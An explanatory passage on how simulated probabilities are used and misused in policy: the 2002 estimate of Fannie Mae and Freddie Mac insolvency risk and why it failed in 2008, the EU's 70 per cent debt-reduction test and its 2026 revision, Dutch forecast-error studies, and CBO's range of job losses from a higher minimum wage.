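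A long period of low rates was not especially rare either. Across all starting points, about one run in 100 met the first two conditions for a fall. The count dropped from 29,709 to zero when the yield curve also had to have the right shape, with yields on six other maturities within 10 per cent of their stipulated values, so the credit-loss condition could not reduce it further. Stiglitz and colleagues separately combined the credit losses with only the first-year change in rates, and also found no cases. Lowering the loss threshold to 0.5 per cent a year did not significantly change their results.

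One in 500,000 is therefore an upper bound that Stiglitz and colleagues offered, not a count from the simulation. It would correspond to six cases in 3 million. They divided $1 trillion of guaranteed debt by 500,000 to get an expected cost of $2 million. This assumes that the government would lose the full $1 trillion in an insolvency, which makes the estimate more cautious.

### The chance of one scenario and the chance of insolvency

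A company can fail in many ways that don't match the regulator's scenario. Adding conditions to that scenario makes it less likely to occur without making the company safer.

Suppose a company can lose money on interest rates and on mortgage defaults, and has $10 billion of capital, just enough to survive a scenario in which it loses $5 billion on each. The two losses are independent, and each has a probability of e⁻ˣ of exceeding x billion dollars. The chance that both exceed $5 billion is e⁻⁵ × e⁻⁵ = e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. But the company fails whenever its total loss exceeds $10 billion, however that loss is divided, and the chance of that is 11e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 2,000.

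An extra 30 per cent of capital would solve the problem in this example, since the chance of losing more than $13 billion is one in 32,000, but it would not be enough if the losses had fat tails. If each loss exceeded x billion dollars with probability 1/(1 + x)², the specified scenario would have a chance of one in 1,296. The chance that at least one of the two losses exceeded $13 billion by itself would be about one in 98.

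The yield-curve condition has the same defect. A decade of low rates with a differently shaped curve might cost the companies more or less than the regulator's scenario, but Stiglitz and colleagues counted all such decades as milder. To estimate the chance of insolvency, they would have needed to calculate the companies' losses in every run and count the runs in which losses exceeded capital.

The losses in the credit-loss condition were also much larger than those the companies held capital against. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the regulator's calculation for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. Under the regulator's model and stress scenario, the companies' fees on these loans exceeded the projected losses until the beginning of 2008. The fees were about 0.2 per cent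 of the loans a year, or at most 2 per cent over ten years, so the projected losses must have been far below the benchmark of 9.4 per cent. The law required only that the test be "reasonably related" to the benchmark. A housing bust could therefore exhaust the companies' capital with losses far below the threshold that Stiglitz and colleagues used.

### The rule of three

An event that never occurs in a simulation may still have a positive probability. If its probability in each run is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np = ln 20, or about 3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n runs with no cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n.

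For 3 million runs, the bound is one in a million. The claim of less than one in 500,000 is therefore safe as a statement about the model, because a probability of one in 500,000 would produce no cases only 0.25 per cent of the time. Stiglitz and colleagues added that the probability might be smaller than one in 3 million, which is possible, but 3 million runs are too few to establish it.

The rule deals only with sampling error, so the bound holds only if the model is right. The historical record gives a much weaker bound, because the interest-rate data cover only about four separate decades. If none of four independent decades contains an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance per decade is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n is too rough with so few observations.) The monthly data contain more information than four yes-or-no answers, but a figure of one in a million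 also requires assuming that the model's equations hold in every period and that the errors of past months are a fair sample of future ones.

Even a small doubt about such assumptions can matter more than the simulated probability. Suppose an official is 99 per cent sure that the model is right and the chance of insolvency is one in 500,000, but sees a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 20. The overall probability is then about one in 2,000. The expected cost of guaranteeing $1 trillion rises from $2 million to about $500 million, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged that such rare events are difficult to analyse and noted that the cost would still be very modest if their estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, but in this example it is wrong by a factor of 250.

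### A short, calm record of mortgage losses

The interest-rate record was fairly long and included the sharp swings of the early 1980s. Its ten-year yields ranged from 3.7 to 15.3 per cent. The credit-loss record had at most 19 yearly values, from which Stiglitz and colleagues had to estimate three coefficients and the size of the random shocks.

Mortgage lenders' losses had also been low in those years. The loss rate in the stress test was more than five times the national rate in any year since 1980. A 19-year record has a 68 per cent chance of missing a once-in-50-years housing bust. A model fitted to a record without one will treat small fluctuations as normal and make a large, lasting rise in losses look almost impossible.

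Assuming a normal curve made this worse. A shock more than five standard deviations above the mean has a chance of about one in 3.5 million under a normal curve, but about one in 620 under a fat-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). Nineteen observations can rarely distinguish the two curves. Stiglitz and colleagues had rejected the normal curve for interest rates because the data showed fat tails. They used it for credit losses, where they had too few data to show much about the tails, and called this part of their approach imperfect.

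The credit-loss equation also leaves out house prices. When prices rise, a borrower who can't pay can sell the house and repay the loan, so defaults cost the lender little. But a large enough fall leaves the house worth less than the debt. The equation makes losses depend only on the previous year's losses, interest rates and chance, so falling house prices could not raise losses in any run.

Four neighbouring states had suffered losses on the scale of the regulator's benchmark within the previous twenty years, so such losses were clearly possible. The risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on how likely most of the country was to suffer them at once. A national bust is extremely unlikely if regional housing markets are independent, but much more likely if easy credit pushes up prices everywhere. National data from years without a bust can't be used to work out how much more likely.

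### The failure in 2008

On 30 June 2008 both companies still passed the stress test. According to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which took over from OFHEO that summer, Fannie Mae had $55.6 billion of capital against a requirement of $36.3 billion, and Freddie Mac had $42.9 billion against $20.1 billion. Freddie Mac's requirement had fallen by about $6 billion since March, even as the housing market was getting worse.

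In early September the government judged both companies insolvent and took control of them. The Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. FHFA's *Annual Report to Congress 2008* noted that their total mortgage credit had legally exceeded 90 times their shareholders' equity. At that ratio, a loss of about 1.1 per cent of the mortgages would wipe out the equity.

Frame and colleagues traced much of the failure to the regulator's model of mortgage defaults. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it while the rule was in force. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted, even though Frame and colleagues had given it the actual paths of house prices and interest rates. The relationship between a borrower's circumstances and the chance of default had changed. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had put down less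 than 10 per cent of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down at least 40 per cent. By the end of 2008, the ratio estimated from more recent data was 16.

Re-estimating the model every quarter cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. Frame and colleagues also tried adding variables such as credit scores, local unemployment and county house prices. They ran the stress test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages with each version of the model, keeping the regulator's path for house prices. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45 per cent of the mortgages they guaranteed.

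| Version of the default model | When projected losses first exceeded the minimum | Projected losses at the takeover, share of loans |
|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added information | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

The house-price path was also too mild. OFHEO had taken it from house prices in a group of southern states, including Texas, between 1984 and 1993. Prices on that path rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new mortgages are at growing risk of default, and fell by 11 per cent from peak to trough, compared with 18 per cent in the national bust. With the actual path of prices and the most detailed default model, projected losses would have exceeded the minimum by the third quarter of 2006. This result depends on hindsight, since nobody in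 2006 knew how far prices would fall, although re-estimating the default model required only data available at the time.

The test also left out any mortgages the companies might buy later. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. When Congress asked its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, whether the test should include new business, GAO (2002) advised against it because the assumptions would be speculative. Leaving out new business was also an assumption, and a poor one for companies that kept buying mortgages throughout the boom.

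OFHEO changed so little partly because the law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to replicate it, which made every substantial revision a cumbersome public process. The companies also had powerful allies in Congress, which controlled OFHEO's budget. OFHEO eventually corrected a different part of the test, the equations for how much the companies lose on each default. Its *Risk-Based Capital Regulation; Loss Severity Amendments* (2008) acknowledged that the old equations understated losses. The correction took effect on 25 June 2008, less than eleven weeks before the takeover.

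### The defence of the study

Frame and colleagues think a stress test can be sound even if its scenario proves too mild. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies would never fail, but the capital needed to survive it might cost more than the extra stability was worth. They also point out that the national fall in house prices was the largest since the indices began, and that credit rating agencies and most investors failed to foresee it too. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would rise at first.

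The 2002 study was more careful than a reader might guess from its headline number. Stiglitz and colleagues stated their three assumptions at the outset and discussed the danger that OFHEO might model the companies' risks badly. They also warned that the capital standard might not reflect the chance of another Great Depression, but they were reassured by an OMB test from the early 1990s, in which both companies survived a simulated ten-year depression with the capital they had in 1990.

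When the study resurfaced after the crash, critics accused the economists of lending their names to Fannie Mae's lobbying. In a statement published in *Joseph Stiglitz, Barney Frank Respond to 'Reckless Endangerment' Allegations* (Solman, 2011), Stiglitz replied that Fannie Mae had placed no constraints on the work and that the economists would have raised a strong warning if they had found a problem. The study also came before the practices that got Fannie Mae into trouble. Stiglitz added that the tests had used the Great Depression as a benchmark. The OMB test cited in the study did, but the data behind the study's own probabilities began in 1958.

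The point about timing has good support. Frame and colleagues' most detailed model, run for the third quarter of 2008, projected losses of 0.3 per cent on loans made in 2003 and 5.6 per cent on loans made in 2006 or 2007. Stiglitz and colleagues wrote before the most damaging mortgages existed, but they did not limit their conclusion to the mortgages of 2002. One reason they gave for trusting the capital rule was that it would require the companies to hold more capital if they took on riskier business. The companies did take on riskier business, but the requirement stayed far too low.

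The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, also defended the estimate. Its *Clearing the Air on "Too Big To Fail"* (2011) objected to a critic who had compared the $2 million with a rescue cost that had by then reached $160 billion. The $2 million was an expected cost, so it should not be expected to match the actual cost if disaster strikes. Someone who agrees to pay $6 if a die lands on six will lose $1 on average, and has not been dishonest about the odds if a six comes up.

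This is a fair objection to comparing the two sums, but a failure can still be strong evidence about the odds. After the insolvency, the official who gave the model a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong should think it about 250 times as likely to be badly wrong as not. The comparison with a die also assumes that the rare event in the study happened, but Frame and colleagues note that the companies became insolvent without the stress scenario occurring. The crash therefore shows that Stiglitz and colleagues were wrong to treat one in 500,000 as an upper limit on the chance of insolvency, not that it was the wrong probability for that scenario.

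## European Union debt rules: a simulated probability with legal force

In the European Union, a simulated probability helps determine how far a government must cut its deficit. Under the fiscal rules of April 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, simulates a country's public debt 10,000 times and counts how often the debt falls. It draws the shocks from quarterly data that mostly go back to 2000, so it has about a hundred observations of each input, whereas the Fannie Mae study had at most 19 for mortgage losses.

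### The 70 per cent test

The EU's reference values are 60 per cent of GDP for public debt and 3 per cent for the yearly budget deficit. A government that exceeds them has four years to adjust its budget, or up to seven if it commits to investment and reform. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) explains that, after this period, debt must be on a plausibly downward path or stay below 60 per cent. The deficit must stay below 3 per cent for ten years without new measures.

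Under the plausibility tests in Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024), debt must fall, or stay at a prudent level, in several fixed scenarios, such as one with higher interest rates relative to growth. The risk that debt does not fall in the five years after the adjustment must also be "sufficiently low", a condition that *Assessing the Debt Sustainability Analysis Methodology in the EU's New Economic Governance* reviewed for the European Parliament. The regulation lets the Commission set the threshold, and the Commission requires a 70 per cent probability that debt will be lower at the end of the five years than at the start.

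The European Commission's *Debt Sustainability Monitor 2025* (2026), a yearly review of debt risks, projects each government's debt, taking its policy as given. To apply the rules, the Commission starts from the criteria and looks for an adjustment that meets them. A plan has to meet every criterion, so the simulation determines the size of the adjustment only in countries where it is the strictest test.

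The main reason to simulate is that the same level of debt is riskier in some countries than in others. *Stochastic public debt projections using the historical variance-covariance matrix approach* (Berti, 2013) applied an early version of the method to 24 EU countries, and the spread of results differed widely with each country's economic history. The regulation also requires a "replicable, predictable and transparent methodology", and resampling past data is fairly easy to replicate. The European Commission argues that resampling is less likely to go wrong than a model like the European Central Bank's, which relies on estimated relationships between economic variables.

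### One simulated path

The debt ratio changes from year to year according to

dₜ = dₜ₋₁ × (1 + iₜ) / (1 + gₜ) − bₜ + fₜ,

where d is debt as a percentage of GDP, i is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth of GDP in current prices. The primary balance b is the budget balance before interest payments, and f covers other changes, such as borrowing to buy assets.

Debt of 100 per cent of GDP falls to 99.0 per cent if the interest rate is 3 per cent, growth is 4 per cent and the primary balance is zero. If growth is only 2 per cent and there is a primary deficit of 1 per cent, debt rises to 102.0 per cent. The slower growth alone adds 1.9 points to a debt of 100 per cent, but only 0.8 points to a debt of 40 per cent.

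To simulate a path, the Commission:

1. Calculates the quarter-to-quarter changes in growth, the primary balance, and short-term and long-term interest rates. It adds the exchange rate for six countries outside the euro area.
2. Regresses each change on earlier changes in the same series, using four of them for growth and one for everything else. It keeps the residuals, which are the part of each change that the earlier ones don't predict.
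3. Draws 20 quarters at random, with repeats allowed. It takes all the residuals from a quarter together, so inputs that moved together in the past also do so in the simulation.
4. Rebuilds the changes from the regressions, adds them up into yearly shocks and applies these to its baseline forecast.

The debt equation then gives one five-year path, and 10,000 paths give the output distribution, which economists draw as a widening fan.

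A shock to growth or to the primary balance applies only to the year it occurs, but a shock to long-term interest rates affects borrowing costs for several years because a government refinances its debt gradually. If a country's debt has an average maturity of five years or more, a one-point rise in the first year adds 0.2 points to the cost of its long-term debt that year, 0.4 points the next year and a full point by the fifth. For a country with long-term debt of 100 per cent of GDP, the rise adds about 3 points to the debt ratio over five years, compared with about 1 point from a single year of growth one point below forecast.

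### Why persistence matters

Suppose debt is 100 per cent of GDP, and a shock with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points hits the debt ratio each year. If the shocks are independent, their variances add, and the debt ratio after five years has a standard deviation of √5 × 2, or about 4.5 points. If the first year's shock instead repeats in full every year, the standard deviation is 5 × 2 = 10 points.

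Under a normal curve, a 70 per cent chance of a fall requires a forecast fall of 0.524 standard deviations, which is the safety margin in the last column.

| Yearly shocks | Standard deviation of debt after five years | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to reverse (correlation of −0.5 from year to year) | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Independent | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Partly persist (correlation of 0.5) | 6.7 | 3.5 |
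| One shock repeats in full | 10.0 | 5.2 |

A margin of 5.2 points instead of 2.3 requires a primary balance almost 0.6 per cent of GDP higher each year. In a €3 trillion economy, that means about €17 billion a year in extra taxes or spending cuts.

The probability that debt falls also depends on the horizon. With independent shocks, a forecast fall of 0.47 points a year gives a 59 per cent chance of lower debt after one year, 70 per cent after five and 77 per cent after ten. Darvas, Huertas and colleagues (2025), in *What will it take to stabilise debt in advanced countries?*, also kept the 70 per cent probability, but estimated the primary balance that would eventually stabilise debt instead of the one that would lower it within five years.

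### The 2026 revision

Until the latest edition of its review, the Commission drew each quarter's shocks independently from a normal distribution. In *The Stochastic Simulations of the Commission's Debt Sustainability Analysis*, Bec, Courtoy and colleagues (2025) criticised both the independence and the normality assumptions and proposed the current method. A working group then agreed to the change. The European Commission (2024) had planned for the group to include national experts, Commission staff and the European Central Bank.

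Allowing for persistence narrowed the fan in every country except Spain, where the width stayed the same. The table gives the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of debt in 2030, in points of GDP, and the probability that debt will be higher in 2030 than in 2025 if policy does not change.

| Country | Width, old method | Width, new method | Chance of higher debt, old | Chance of higher debt, new |
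|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51.7 | 40.0 | 25% | 15% |
| Portugal | 43.6 | 30.0 | 33% | 27% |
| Spain | 26.2 | 26.2 | 34% | 42% |
| Austria | 28.7 | 20.4 | 73% | 82% |
| Average of 27 countries | 29.8 | 22.9 | 64% | 65% |

The fan narrowed because quarterly changes in erratic series, especially the primary balance, tend to reverse. Suppose the balance varies independently each quarter around a fixed level, with variance s². The change between any two quarters then has variance 2s², whether they are three months or a year apart. The old method added up four independent quarterly changes and got 8s² for the year, so its standard deviation was twice the correct value. Regressing each change on the previous one reduces the error, but the standard deviation is still about 1.3 times the correct value.

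In Portugal, the change in the fan's width alone moved the result across the Commission's threshold. If debt follows a normal curve, passing required a forecast fall in debt of at least 8.9 points with the old fan and requires 6.1 with the new one. The published probabilities imply a forecast fall of about 7.3 points under both methods, so the same forecast failed with the old fan and passes with the new one. The Commission lowered the simulation's risk signal for Portugal from high to medium, but left the country's overall rating at medium.

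The probability of rising debt in Spain went up by 8 percentage points although the fan was as wide as before, so the centre or shape of the distribution must have changed. Raising the forecast by about 2 points of GDP would have had the same effect.

These changes are large compared with sampling error. With 10,000 draws, a probability of 70 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point, while the new method changed countries' probabilities by an average of 5 points, up or down.

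The revision kept the strong assumption that each simulated year starts again from the baseline forecast, so a budget that deteriorates by 1 per cent of GDP in one year largely recovers in the next. The European Commission describes the shocks as "temporary" in one formal country assessment, *Annexes to COM(2024)598* (2024). If yearly changes in the primary balance are independent, have a standard deviation of 1 point and disappear after a year, the standard deviation of debt after five years is √5, or 2.2 points. If the changes stay in the budget, the first counts five times, the second four times and so on, and the standard deviation is √(25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1), or 7.4 points. Real budgets probably fall in between, since tax revenue recovers after a recession but a pension increase usually stays.

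### Crises in the record

Before estimating anything, the Commission clips each quarterly data series, replacing values below the 5th percentile with the 5th percentile and values above the 95th with the 95th.

There is a good argument for clipping. The computer draws 20 quarters from a hundred, so each quarter has an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Without clipping, almost a fifth of the simulated five-year periods would repeat the worst quarter of the pandemic.

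But the Commission's clipping works against one aim of the revision, which was to allow for fat tails, because it removes more risk when the true tails are fatter. It reduces the standard deviation of a normal curve by about 9 per cent, and that of the fat-tailed Student's t curve in the mortgage example by about 31 per cent.

The treatment of crises also affects the fiscal multiplier, a fixed number in the European Commission's projections that measures how much GDP falls when a government cuts its deficit by 1 per cent of GDP. The Commission reports that published estimates average 0.74 when they include crises and 0.62 when they don't. It has lowered its own value from 0.75 to 0.6 to match normal times. With debt at 100 per cent of GDP, a cut of 1 per cent of GDP now reduces the projected debt ratio by about 0.4 points in the first year instead of 0.25, before counting the tax revenue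 lost to slower growth. The lower value makes deficit cuts look more effective, although some governments will have to make them in a recession, when multipliers tend to be larger.

An analyst can also test whether the typical size of shocks changed during the sample period. *Refinements to the Probabilistic Approach to Fiscal Sustainability Analysis* tests for such changes and also allows shocks that don't follow a normal distribution. The choice of sample period can easily matter more than the shape of the distribution, as the Dutch government's forecasters found.

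### The Dutch study of forecast errors

Lanser and Kranendonk (2008), in *Investigating uncertainty in macroeconomic forecasts by stochastic simulation*, examined the main forecasting model of CPB, the Dutch planning bureau. The model had about 2,600 equations. They divided the uncertainty in its forecasts into four sources:

- Provisional data: official statistics that the statistics office later revises.
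- Outside variables: inputs that the model does not calculate, mainly world trade and international prices.
- Parameters: the estimated strength of the relationships in the model.
- Residuals: the part of past behaviour that the equations failed to explain.

They varied the inputs in 46 separate experiments of 2,000 runs each and added up the variances. The table gives the variance shares in per cent, and some totals differ from 100 because of rounding.

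| Source | GDP, year 1 | GDP, year 4 | Investment, year 1 | Investment, year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional data | 15 | 5 | 55 | 16 |
| Outside variables | 73 | 83 | 16 | 44 |
| Parameters | 7 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Residuals | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Better equations would have reduced the uncertainty about GDP very little, because most of it came from foreign events that are hard to predict. More than half of the uncertainty about investment one year ahead came from not knowing the recent past. Lanser and Kranendonk call these shares indicative because they estimated each source separately and parameter errors probably overlap with the residuals.

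A 1994 CPB study used data dominated by the volatile 1970s and early 1980s. Its standard error for GDP after four years was 5.7 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent in the 2008 study. For consumer prices, the standard error fell from 14.8 to 2.5 per cent. Lanser and Kranendonk attribute most of the reduction to the calmer period covered by the new data, although the model had also changed. Increasing the number of runs from 125 to 2,000 changed the part of the GDP error due to outside variables only from 2.35 to 2.51 per cent.

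They also compared the simulated errors with the errors in CPB's published forecasts, in percentage points. The longer-horizon figures are for average yearly growth over about four years.

| Variable | One year ahead, simulated | One year ahead, actual | Four years ahead, simulated | Four years ahead, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Consumption | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
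| Investment | 6.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Consumer prices | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Export prices | 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Wages | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

One year ahead, the simulated errors were about the right size for GDP but too large for wages and investment. CPB's staff could improve on the model for those variables because they knew about signed wage agreements and building permits. Four years ahead, the actual errors were larger than the simulated ones for all eight variables compared, and about 1.6 times as large for GDP.

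Part of the explanation is that Lanser and Kranendonk left out uncertainty about government policy, which probably matters more over four years than over one. They also found that CPB had underestimated world trade growth by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year. They still centred the simulation on CPB's existing forecasts, so it reproduced the spread of past errors but not their bias.

The same criticism applies to the Commission's simulation. It resamples changes in economic data, not errors in past debt forecasts, so its fan chart shows how much the economy fluctuates around a forecast that the Commission assumes is right on average.

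### When the baseline is wrong

A 70 per cent probability depends on the middle of the distribution, so it is much less sensitive to the tails than a probability of one in 500,000. For a country with a fan of average width, the standard deviation of debt after five years is about 8.9 points and the safety margin is 4.7 points. If the true standard deviation were 1.6 times as large, as for Dutch GDP, the probability that debt falls would be 63 per cent instead of 70.

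An error in the centre of the distribution has a larger effect. If the government's primary balance is 1 per cent of GDP worse than planned in each of the five years, debt ends about 5 points higher and the probability drops to 49 per cent. Wieland's *Debt sustainability analysis*, another study for the European Parliament, found the EU's method weak on transparency, robustness and credibility. It recommended stress tests of the adjustment period, when a government still has to make the cuts that the simulation assumes.

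By early 2025, 22 governments had submitted their first plans under the new rules, and the EU had approved most of them, according to Bruegel. France planned to let its net public spending, which excludes items such as interest, grow by a total of 5.41 per cent between 2024 and 2029, less than the 8.2 per cent in the European Commission's reference path. The government that wrote the plan lost a vote of no confidence within two months, but its successor kept the spending target (Bruegel, 2025). In its latest review, the Commission estimated a 95 per cent chance that French debt will be higher in 2030 than in 2025 if policy does not change.

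Governments have since gained more room to spend on defence. The Council of the EU says this flexibility gives them time to fit the spending into their budgets, but the extra borrowing still adds to debt. Agence Europe reported in *Government deficit at 2.9% of GDP and government debt at 87.8%* that public debt across the EU rose from 80.7 to 81.7 per cent of GDP during 2025. This rise does not breach the 70 per cent probability test, which applies only after the adjustment.

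The European Commission projects that EU debt will reach 100 per cent of GDP in 2036 without new measures, but will be more than 20 percentage points lower if governments carry out their plans in full. The national watchdogs that monitor public finances doubt that governments will do so. In the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025), fewer than 40 per cent of them considered their country's spending path plausible. The share had risen to about half by the following winter, but the network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026) found that only just over a quarter expected their country to meet its 2026 spending target in full.

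## The US minimum wage: turning conflicting studies into one distribution

The European Commission could draw its shocks from a long record of each country's economy. The US has never had a $15 federal minimum wage, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, had no such record to use. It relied on published studies of mostly smaller increases, whose findings conflicted on whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs at all.

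### Three estimates

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, though many states have set higher ones. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* (2019) estimated that increasing the federal minimum to $15 by 2025 would raise pay for about 17 million workers and, in its central estimate, leave 1.3 million people without work in an average week. CBO gave a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million jobs.

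CBO (2021) analysed a later bill with the same target, and CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) analysed a bill to raise the minimum wage to $17 by 2029. None of the bills became law, so there is no outcome to compare with the estimates. The table gives job losses in millions.

| Report | Workers directly affected | Loss with inputs at their medians | Median of the simulation | Mean of the simulation | Two-thirds range |
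|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 ($15) | 17 | 1.3 (headline) | not given | not given | 0 to 3.7 |
| 2021 ($15) | 17 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 (headline) | 0 to 2.7 |
| 2023 ($17) | 8.9 | not given | 0.5 | 0.7 (headline) | 0 to 1.4 |

### How CBO calculated the range

The employment elasticity is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in wages that caused it. If a 10 per cent raise reduces employment by 5 per cent, the elasticity is −0.5.

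Many studies measure the change in the minimum wage instead of the change in workers' own wages. Raising the minimum from $7.50 to $15 doubles it, but someone who already earns $12 gets only 25 per cent more. Studies of teenagers also usually count all teenagers, including those who earn too much to be affected. Past increases affected about a quarter of employed teenagers and raised their wages by about 60 per cent as much as the minimum. To convert these studies to an own-wage elasticity, CBO multiplied their results by about 6.5, which turned −0.07 into −0.46.

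With the own-wage elasticity, the calculation is

jobs lost = workers affected × percentage wage rise × size of the elasticity.

CBO did this for each worker in a large survey and added up the results. Using its published averages for the $15 minimum gives nearly the same answer.

| | Teenagers | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers affected | 2.9 million | 14.1 million | 17 million |
| Average wage rise | 28% | 19% | |
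| Jobs lost, low elasticity (about 0 for both) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Jobs lost, middle elasticity (−0.829 and −0.269) | 0.67 million | 0.72 million | 1.4 million |
| Jobs lost, high elasticity (−1.658 and −0.806) | 1.35 million | 2.16 million | 3.5 million |

The middle total is slightly above the published 1.3 million, probably because the published inputs are rounded.

CBO calculated the 1.3 million by setting wage growth and the elasticity at their medians, and used random draws only for the range. In each of 1,000 runs, it drew one percentile for wage growth and another, independently, for the elasticity. It then reported the middle two-thirds of the results. CBO drew the percentiles from uniform distributions, but the resulting elasticities are not uniform. For adults, the 50th percentile is −0.269 and the 83rd is −0.806, so the distribution has a long tail on the side of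 large job losses. The same draw set the elasticity for teenagers and adults, so the two always moved together.

Wage growth matters because faster growth leaves fewer workers below $15 in 2025. CBO based its distribution for wage growth on how much growth had varied over past five-year periods. This uncertainty seems to have added little to the range of job losses, since the high elasticity alone gives a loss of 3.5 million jobs, close to the range's upper end of 3.7 million.

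CBO held everything else constant in every run. It named future state minimum wages as a source of uncertainty but left them out of the range. It also assumed that workers who kept their jobs would work the same hours on average, because the few studies on this disagreed. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2026) has since found that small increases had no detectable effect on hours, but large increases shortened the working week of people with little experience and education by just under an hour, a loss that would not appear in a count of jobs.

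### From eleven studies to one distribution

For the elasticity, CBO relied most on 11 studies that covered all or most of the workers directly affected by an increase. Their short-run estimates were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.9, −1.0, −1.2, −1.7 and −1.7. Three found that a higher minimum wage increases employment, and five found that it reduces employment by about as much as it raises wages, or more.

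For cases like this, Canova proposed using a smoothed histogram of the estimates. A histogram of these estimates would have two peaks, but CBO's distribution has only one. CBO's 2021 note on its methods gives enough detail to compare its probabilities with the studies.

| Short-run elasticity | Number of studies | Share of studies | CBO's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 27% | about 17% |
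| 0 to −0.25 | 3 | 27% | 33% |
| −0.25 to −0.75 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| More negative than −0.75 | 5 | 45% | about 17% |

CBO put a third of the probability in a range that contained none of the 11 studies' estimates. That choice is defensible. If the studies all measure the same effect, with errors in both directions, the true value may well lie between the two groups of estimates. If the effect differs from place to place, a national average could also fall in the middle. But the 33 per cent is CBO's judgment and can't be derived from the 11 estimates alone.

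CBO gave four reasons for departing from them:

- The median is unstable. It is −0.2 for all 11 studies, but removing any one of the six highest estimates moves it to −0.55, halfway across the gap.
- Journals prefer to publish statistically significant results, so the published studies probably exaggerate job losses.
- Several of the studies looked at unusually large increases, which probably have larger effects.
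- The much bigger literature on teenagers finds modest effects, and adults' jobs are probably no more sensitive than teenagers' jobs.

The first reason suggests an elasticity more negative than −0.2, and the other three suggest one less negative than the studies report. CBO chose a median of −0.25 and a mean of −0.29, compared with a simple average of −0.55 across the 11 studies.

CBO also declined to weight the studies by their statistical precision, as a standard meta-analysis does. Suppose one study estimates −0.1 with a standard error of 0.05, and another estimates −1.0 with a standard error of 0.2. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error gives weights of 400 and 25, for a combined estimate of −0.15 with a standard error of about 0.05. This looks more certain than either estimate, even though the two conflict. Some meta-analyses add an allowance for such disagreement,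 but that doesn't show which study used a better comparison. CBO thought most of the uncertainty came from the design of the studies and from whether their results would apply elsewhere. It gave more weight to comparisons between states with similar labour markets and to studies of federal increases, but it described these preferences in words and didn't publish a weight for each study.

Finally, CBO allowed for time, since employers can replace more workers with machines given several years. Among the studies that reported both short-run and long-run elasticities, the median ratio of long-run to short-run was 1.5, so CBO multiplied its short-run elasticity of −0.25 by 1.5 to get a long-run elasticity of −0.38.

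### How rival readings would change the estimate

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that supports higher minimum wages, thought CBO's estimate of job losses was too high. Its *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* (2019) argued that the best recent research pointed towards smaller losses, yet CBO had adopted larger elasticities than in its 2014 report. That argument is about the quality of the studies, since counting each study equally would have made CBO's estimate of job losses even higher.

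Two literature reviews give a better idea of how much the interpretation of the studies matters. Arindrajit Dube, in a 2019 review for the British government, reported a median elasticity of −0.17 and found similar short-run and long-run effects. David Neumark and Peter Shirley, in a 2021 working paper, collected eight estimates for directly affected workers, with a median of −0.13 and a mean of −0.27. Those estimates were elasticities with respect to the minimum wage, so CBO multiplied them by 1.66 to make them comparable with its own, giving −0.22 and −0.45.

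The table applies each reading to the 17 million affected workers and their average raise of 21 per cent. It leaves out two CBO adjustments that roughly cancel out, one for the unusual size of the increase and one for the small share of teenagers among those affected.

| Reading of the literature | Short-run elasticity | Long-run multiplier | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dube, median | −0.17 | 1 | 0.6 million |
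| Dube, median, with CBO's multiplier | −0.17 | 1.5 | 0.9 million |
| Neumark and Shirley, median | −0.22 | 1.5 | 1.2 million |
| CBO, median | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 million |
| CBO, mean | −0.29 | 1.5 | 1.6 million |
| Neumark and Shirley, mean | −0.45 | 1.5 | 2.4 million |
| Simple average of CBO's 11 studies | −0.55 | 1.5 | 3.0 million |

The choice between a median and a mean matters more here than the choice of review. The two reviews have similar medians, so switching from Dube's to Neumark and Shirley's changes the result by only 0.3 million jobs if both use the same multiplier. Switching from Neumark and Shirley's median to their mean changes it by 1.2 million, because a few studies with very large job losses pull the mean away from the median.

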